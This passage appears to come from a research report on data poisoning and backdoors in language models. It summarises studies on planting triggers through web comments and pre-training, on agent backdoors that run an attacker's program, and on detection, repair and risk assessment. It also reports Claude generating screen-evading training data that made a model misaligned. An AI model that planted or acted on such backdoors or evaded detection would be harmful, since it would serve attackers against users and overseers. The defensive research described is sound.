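or about 0.13%. At that rate an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Most of the failures are simply pages without comments, so the number of comments actually posted would be far smaller.

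But I would not read this as the price of the attack by Souly and colleagues, because their poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens, whereas the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In a test, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. Advertisements did not work as a way in because their content never appears in the extracted text.

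### Does the poison survive later training?

Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, the largest model favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning shrank this difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6, but smaller models kept more of the bias.

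Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and poisoned only the pre-training data. They then used clean training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, first fine-tuning it on examples, then training it on preferences between answers, and finally using reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

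When 0.1% of the data was poisoned and the trigger was a certain kind of ordinary file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests. On average, a single attempt produced the command 50.9% of the time. In the smallest model, the figure for 32 attempts was only 13.1%. A rare string of characters was a much weaker trigger, with a figure of 10.5% in the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

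Perhaps the two results differ because only the backdoor depends on a trigger. Fine-tuning reshapes ordinary answers, including those affected by the bias towards Boeing, but it has little to correct in a backdoor that stays inactive during clean training. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that clean examples teach the agent to use its tools without contradicting what it learned earlier about the trigger. Poisoned documents that described the rule in ordinary prose were much more effective than imitations of conversations, and they are also harder to filter out.

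The main experiment used about 100 million tokens of poison. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, and the backdoor did not appear in any of the finished agents. Document length partly explains why this result differs from that of Souly and colleagues. These documents had only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained some 50,000 tokens instead of 420,000. In a run with 2,500 documents, which is a closer match in tokens and used the rare string, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests within 32 attempts. A harmful action that survives agent training thus seems to need much more poison than gibberish does, though most of the settings with less poison were run only once, and chance may account for part of the difference.

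### Clean data can strengthen poison

Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than pre-training, but the number of poisoned examples still matters more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on an agent model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. However, the runs used only 795 to 3,181 clean examples, which is a narrow basis for the claim that more clean data gives no protection.

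An attack's success also depends on which examples the attacker poisons. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) changed only this choice, keeping the model, the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same, and the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments choose the examples at random, so they may underestimate an attacker who chooses well.

Adding clean data to a training set can make the poisoned data in it effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists, it still answered in English. But when they added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the copy answered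 Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to credit the task, and nothing happens in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The share of the trait that appears when Michael starts a conversation is

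L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)),

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists a change tied to the task or to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/31.3, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 76%. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

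The effect also appeared in a small image classifier that had learned to label marked digits as "7". It extended the error to other marked digits in 9.8% of cases, and in 60.5% after the researchers added correctly labelled, unmarked digits. However, the German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned examples regardless of the amount of clean data, and Clarke and colleagues tested only small models and did not test pre-training. Even so, the result undermines the common safety check of training a model on a purchased dataset alone. A company may find nothing wrong this way, then create the backdoor itself by mixing the dataset with its own data.

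### Feedback and automated attacks

There is much less evidence on feedback poisoning. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data failed to create a backdoor that works whatever the request. Poisoning 5% would take many dishonest raters. But Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind did not vary the mix of clean and poisoned data, so the threshold may depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage.

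The closest recent experiment, *Rapid Poison* (2026), studies a safety filter that developers retrain on newly reported attacks. Software generates 1,000 training examples from 300 submitted ones, so each poisoned submission counts three or four times.

The working group also asked whether attacks can be automated. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training data meant to pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

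### What signatures and component lists can prove

An attacker can skip the training data and publish a harmful model. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One of them gave an outsider access to the computer that loaded it. The model file contained ordinary malicious code, which a scanner can look for. A backdoor in the parameters is a pattern of numbers, with no such code to find.

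A digital signature lets a customer check that a model file comes from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. This protects against a swapped file, but it would not have helped against the attack by Hu and colleagues, where an honest developer trains on poisoned web pages and could then sign the model in good faith. A component list names the datasets and earlier models behind a product, so customers can find out whether they are affected once someone has discovered a bad component. However, it can't show that one page among billions in a listed dataset is poisoned, and it depends on the honesty of whoever wrote it.

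Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, match each of OWASP's ten main risks for language models to known types of software weakness. They link data and model poisoning to failures to verify the data's origin and signature. Those weaknesses describe a tampered dataset, but not a comment planted on a web page, because somebody really did post it there. For planted comments, Graf and colleagues propose checking where each part of a page came from. Developers could strip comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what outsiders have added.

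## Can a compromised model be detected and repaired, and can the risk be measured?

Debar and colleagues ask whether and how quickly defenders can detect a backdoor, whether they can repair the model, and whether that requires retraining it from scratch. The paper leaves these questions open, though its conclusion calls detecting backdoors "intrinsically difficult".

### Why a hidden trigger is hard to find

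A model with a backdoor passes ordinary tests, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the example of the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which one small model reads as four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. The number of possible four-token phrases is

49,152⁴ ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸,

so a tester who tried a million per second would need about 185,000 years. The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour, which may look like an ordinary mistake.

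More sophisticated searches use the model's internal calculations to find input changes that make suspicious output more likely. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, this approach recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as sampling random sentences did. Khilar also cites a later scanner that found 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm. It looks for the unusual share of the model's attention (the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens) that trigger tokens draw as a side effect of the backdoor.

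### What the proof of undetectable backdoors covers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that no practical detector can find certain backdoors. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers a classifier h and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application x into a nearly identical x′ such that

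h(x′) = −h(x),

where the outputs +1 and −1 stand for approval and refusal. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h from an honestly trained classifier.

One construction works for any classifier, but it only fools a tester who can do no more than send inputs and read outputs. The company adds a check that reverses the classifier's answer when an application contains a valid digital signature made with the company's secret key. It hides the signature in small details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. If the signature scheme is secure, the bank cannot find any input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Even seeing some triggered applications would not help the bank make another.

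The other construction also fools someone who has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of network, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. Training starts from random numbers, which the attacker replaces with rigged numbers that look random. Detecting the change would require solving problems that researchers believe, but have not proved, to be intractable. Khilar cites later work that extends such results to larger image models, including some built on transformers.

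Both constructions assume that the attacker trains the model. An attacker who can only plant data has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves this for attacks in which the secret rule enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If m such examples are enough to teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and obtain a model that has learned the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded on an easy rule, and both did no better than chance on a hard one.

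But the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and someone facing an unknown trigger lacks them. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the rule and does not show that anyone would notice the backdoor. It would help most after an incident, if the logs contain enough of the inputs that activated it.

### Detection tests in 2026

Hasan and Hossain tested a simple method for detecting backdoors in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). They gave a model an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then fed each answer back as the next prompt for up to ten steps. They fine-tuned backdoors into six open models of 3 to 15 billion parameters and tried 20 starting prompts on each. At least one prompt exposed the backdoor in five of the six models. The method needs no access to the weights and takes at most 200 queries, which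 run in minutes.

Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 92.0%, or 23 of 25. Both false alarms came from the clean version of one model, which had drifted into talking about surveillance. Recall, the share of prompts that exposed a backdoor when there was one, was only 19.2%. If every prompt had an independent 19.2% chance of success, 20 prompts would catch

1 − (1 − 0.192)²⁰ ≈ 98.6%

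of backdoored models. The missed model, Gemma-3, therefore suggests that prompts do not fail independently. One miss among six models is weak evidence, since it would happen about 8% of the time even with independent prompts. The counts for each model are more convincing: 10 of the 20 prompts worked on Qwen-3, 7 on Mistral, 4 on Granite, 1 each on Llama and Phi-4, and none on Gemma-3. Success seems to depend mainly on the model, so trying more prompts may not help much when the first 20 have failed.

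The conditions also favoured the method. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, whereas Hasan and Hossain put the share in realistic attacks at 1–3%. A model that receives its own output in place of the user's tends to imitate the users in its training data, most of whom had typed triggers here. The planted answers were explicit labels such as "data exfiltration", much easier to recognise than a subtle flaw in a program.

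In November, Khilar tested a method that reads the weights without running the suspect model. It found all 14 ordinary backdoors in small models, but none of 16 once the attacker adapted. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a scanner that flagged four of five backdoored models but also labelled all 17 clean ones "suspicious", so it cannot confirm that a model is clean.

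An alarm from one of these tools is a good reason to investigate, but silence is a poor reason to trust a model.

### Can a developer repair the model?

The surest repair is to remove the poisoned data and retrain the model. This costs about as much as the original training, and the developer must first find the poisoned data. Restoring a version saved before the attack is cheaper, but the developer must know when the attack happened.

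Further training on clean data takes even fewer resources, but it is unreliable. It weakened a backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues, but many of Hu and colleagues' backdoors still worked afterwards, and it activated Clarke and colleagues' backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can build signature-based backdoors that persist through further training.

Unlearning tries to remove the effect of certain data directly. A common method trains the model to keep its performance on good examples and lose it on unwanted ones, by minimising

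loss on examples to keep − loss on examples to forget.

The Dagstuhl paper cites a 2023 method by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, who made an open model largely forget the Harry Potter books. They knew exactly which text they wanted to remove, but the owner of a backdoored model usually doesn't know what to remove.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, try to get around this problem. They teach the suspect model unrelated material (science questions), then make it unlearn that material while they continue training on clean data. The old backdoor disappears along with the science questions. They observed this effect but do not derive it from a theory.

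In their tests on three models, the trigger worked 93–99% of the time before the repair and about 1% afterwards. After seven earlier methods, including mixing the suspect model's weights with those of a clean one, the trigger still worked 13–60% of the time. The repaired models still answered ordinary questions well. The version that uses the formula above made the models noticeably worse at predicting simple stories. Another version, which rotates the model's internal representation of the science questions, did much less damage.

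The method's inventors produced these results themselves and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. They also added the backdoors by fine-tuning finished models, so the experiment did not test poisoning during pre-training. The reported model sizes are inconsistent, since the text gives two of the models about 1 billion parameters each while the results list them at 7 and 8 billion.

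Rachapudi and colleagues could measure the 1% because they knew the triggers. A model owner who doesn't know the trigger can check whether the repair worked only by using the unreliable detectors described above.

### Five obstacles to assessing risk

If nobody can certify that a model is clean, its users need at least an estimate of the risk. Debar and colleagues list five obstacles to making one, some arising from the technology and others from secrecy.

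| Obstacle | Part due to the technology | Part due to secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Data of unknown origin | There is too much web text to inspect | Outsiders often don't know which data a developer used |
| Opaque models | Even someone with all the parameters cannot read off how the model will behave | Companies withhold the architecture, parameters and training methods |
| Varied uses and users | Children and professionals, or schools and hospitals, need different protection | Little |
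| Task-agnostic design | Nobody can foresee every use | Little |
| Fast change | New data sources and training methods bring new weaknesses | Companies may not say what an update changed |

Disclosure would therefore help most with the first two obstacles and the last. The paper's example of secrecy is GPT-4. OpenAI declined to publish the model's size, hardware, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. In late 2025, *Chasing Shadows* still said that many providers no longer disclosed details of their training data. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but such a summary, like a component list, cannot reveal individual poisoned pages.

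The exact version of a model also matters when measuring risk. *Chasing Shadows* tested models by giving them a secret key, telling them to keep it confidential, and trying 16 kinds of attack to extract it. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against the next. Compression, which reduces the memory a model needs by storing its parameters less precisely, can have a larger effect. Attacks on one distributor's copy of the open model CodeLlama extracted the key in 18% of attempts without compression and in 70% at the strongest compression. These models are old, but a risk estimate for a current model could also become outdated when the model is updated or compressed.

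The working group recommends audits before release, followed by continuous monitoring and updates, for the obstacles that disclosure cannot remove. That is sensible, but auditors still need a definition of harm.

### Who is harmed, and how much?

Debar and colleagues ask which users and applications an attack affects, and what criteria could be used to measure the damage. They are most specific about discrimination, where an attack might cause allocation harm, such as denying a group loans or jobs, or representational harm, such as portraying the group in a demeaning way. They point out that different groups tend to write different prompts, so an attacker could use grammar, cultural references or particular keywords to target only one group.

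Kaneko's experiments include backdoors from earlier research that respond to a writing style or sentence structure instead of a fixed word. An attacker who knew how a group writes could use its style as the trigger, though some outsiders would set it off and some members would not. The experiments do not test whether such an attack would cause serious harm to a real group.

Average scores would hide this kind of damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives bad answers to 5% of all users, and an attack raises the rate to 25% for a group that makes up 2% of them. The overall rate rises only to 5.4%, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. To test for this usefully, developers would need to measure results by group, but they may not know who their users are, and asking creates a privacy problem.

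Groups can also get worse protection without an attacker. At the November 2025 seminar, Wojciech Kusa of the Polish research institute NASK warned that safety training that works in English may not work in other languages. Assessors need to measure this difference first, or they may blame an attacker for a weakness that was already there.

### Proposals for measuring the risk

The report by Günnemann and colleagues includes a four-part threat model proposed by a working group at that seminar, whose members included Lupu. An organisation first identifies its critical assets and how much harm losing them would cause. It then works out which weaknesses in the system could lead to that loss, and who might exploit them, including hostile states, insiders and people who cause accidents. Finally, it scores each scenario by combining its likelihood with its severity.

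This approach starts from one application in one organisation, so it largely avoids the difficulty of assessing a model that wasn't designed for a specific task. A bank, for example, can consider how the model could harm the bank without having to know everything the model might do.

The group also describes two ways of looking at the total risk. The weakest-link view considers only the easiest route for an attacker, while the full attack-surface view adds up all the routes. Suppose there are three independent routes with invented success chances of 10%, 8% and 8%. The risk is 10% by the easiest route, but the chance that at least one route works is

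1 − 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 24%.

If the organisation closes the easiest route completely, the weakest-link figure falls only to 8%, but the total falls to about 15%. The calculation of the total assumes that the routes are independent. If all three depend on the same flaw in the model, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the total with all three open will be closer to 10%.

The percentages behind the likelihood scores are harder to find. Without data on how often AI security incidents occur, the scores are mostly expert guesses. Kathrin Grosse of IBM Research suggested at the seminar that organisations should report these incidents, which could eventually provide that data.

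Another group proposed a certificate for AI systems, modelled on existing schemes for wireless devices and cars. The certifier would define the system's tasks and possible harms, measure how likely users are to encounter those harms, and update the certificate as conditions change. The group suggested measuring this likelihood with a population of AI agents that behave like the intended users, and showing customers the result on a badge. These agents would be good at finding everyday failures, but they would probably miss a backdoor because typical users don't type the trigger. The certifier would therefore need to simulate attackers as well.

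A third group looked at benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models and defences. Developers can train on a published test, so a high score may only mean that the model has seen the questions. The group recommends keeping a benchmark's framework fixed while changing its content, running several attacks that adapt to the defence, and publishing new benchmarks regularly. It also found that results on many items in existing benchmarks are correlated, so a smaller, well-chosen set could save money.

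Changing a test's content makes results harder to compare over time, since a lower score may come from a weaker model or a harder test. Adaptive attacks similarly make defences harder to compare with each other, because each attack is built for a specific defence. The group acknowledges the second problem but does not solve it.

### How reliable is the published evidence?

Risk estimates also depend on research that has weaknesses. *Chasing Shadows*, published in December 2025, checked 72 papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences of 2023 and 2024 for nine common pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them.

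The most common pitfall, found in 73.6% of the papers, was failing to identify the exact model. Because versions of a model can differ, as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo do, other researchers may be unable to reproduce those results. Almost half the papers generalized their findings to models they hadn't tested, without enough evidence. In about 65%, test data had leaked into training or probably had. To measure the effect of leakage, the reviewers added 20% of a test set to the fine-tuning data of models that look for software flaws. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11.

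A paper with a pitfall can still have a correct conclusion. Researchers often cannot rule out leakage when a company hides its training data, and the reviewers labeled some cases as likely based on the dates alone. About half the papers used language models as security tools rather than studying attacks on them.

The pitfalls weaken some claims more than others. Researchers can show that an attack is possible by making it work on one model, even if the version number is unclear. A success rate is less reliable because it can change with the version, the prompt or the compression. Claims that a defence works are the least reliable, since the defence is meant to hold against attackers the researchers did not test. Hasan and Hossain avoid part of the problem by stating each model's size and compression and publishing their code. But they tested only small open models, so their result of five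 out of six is not an estimate for a commercial chatbot.
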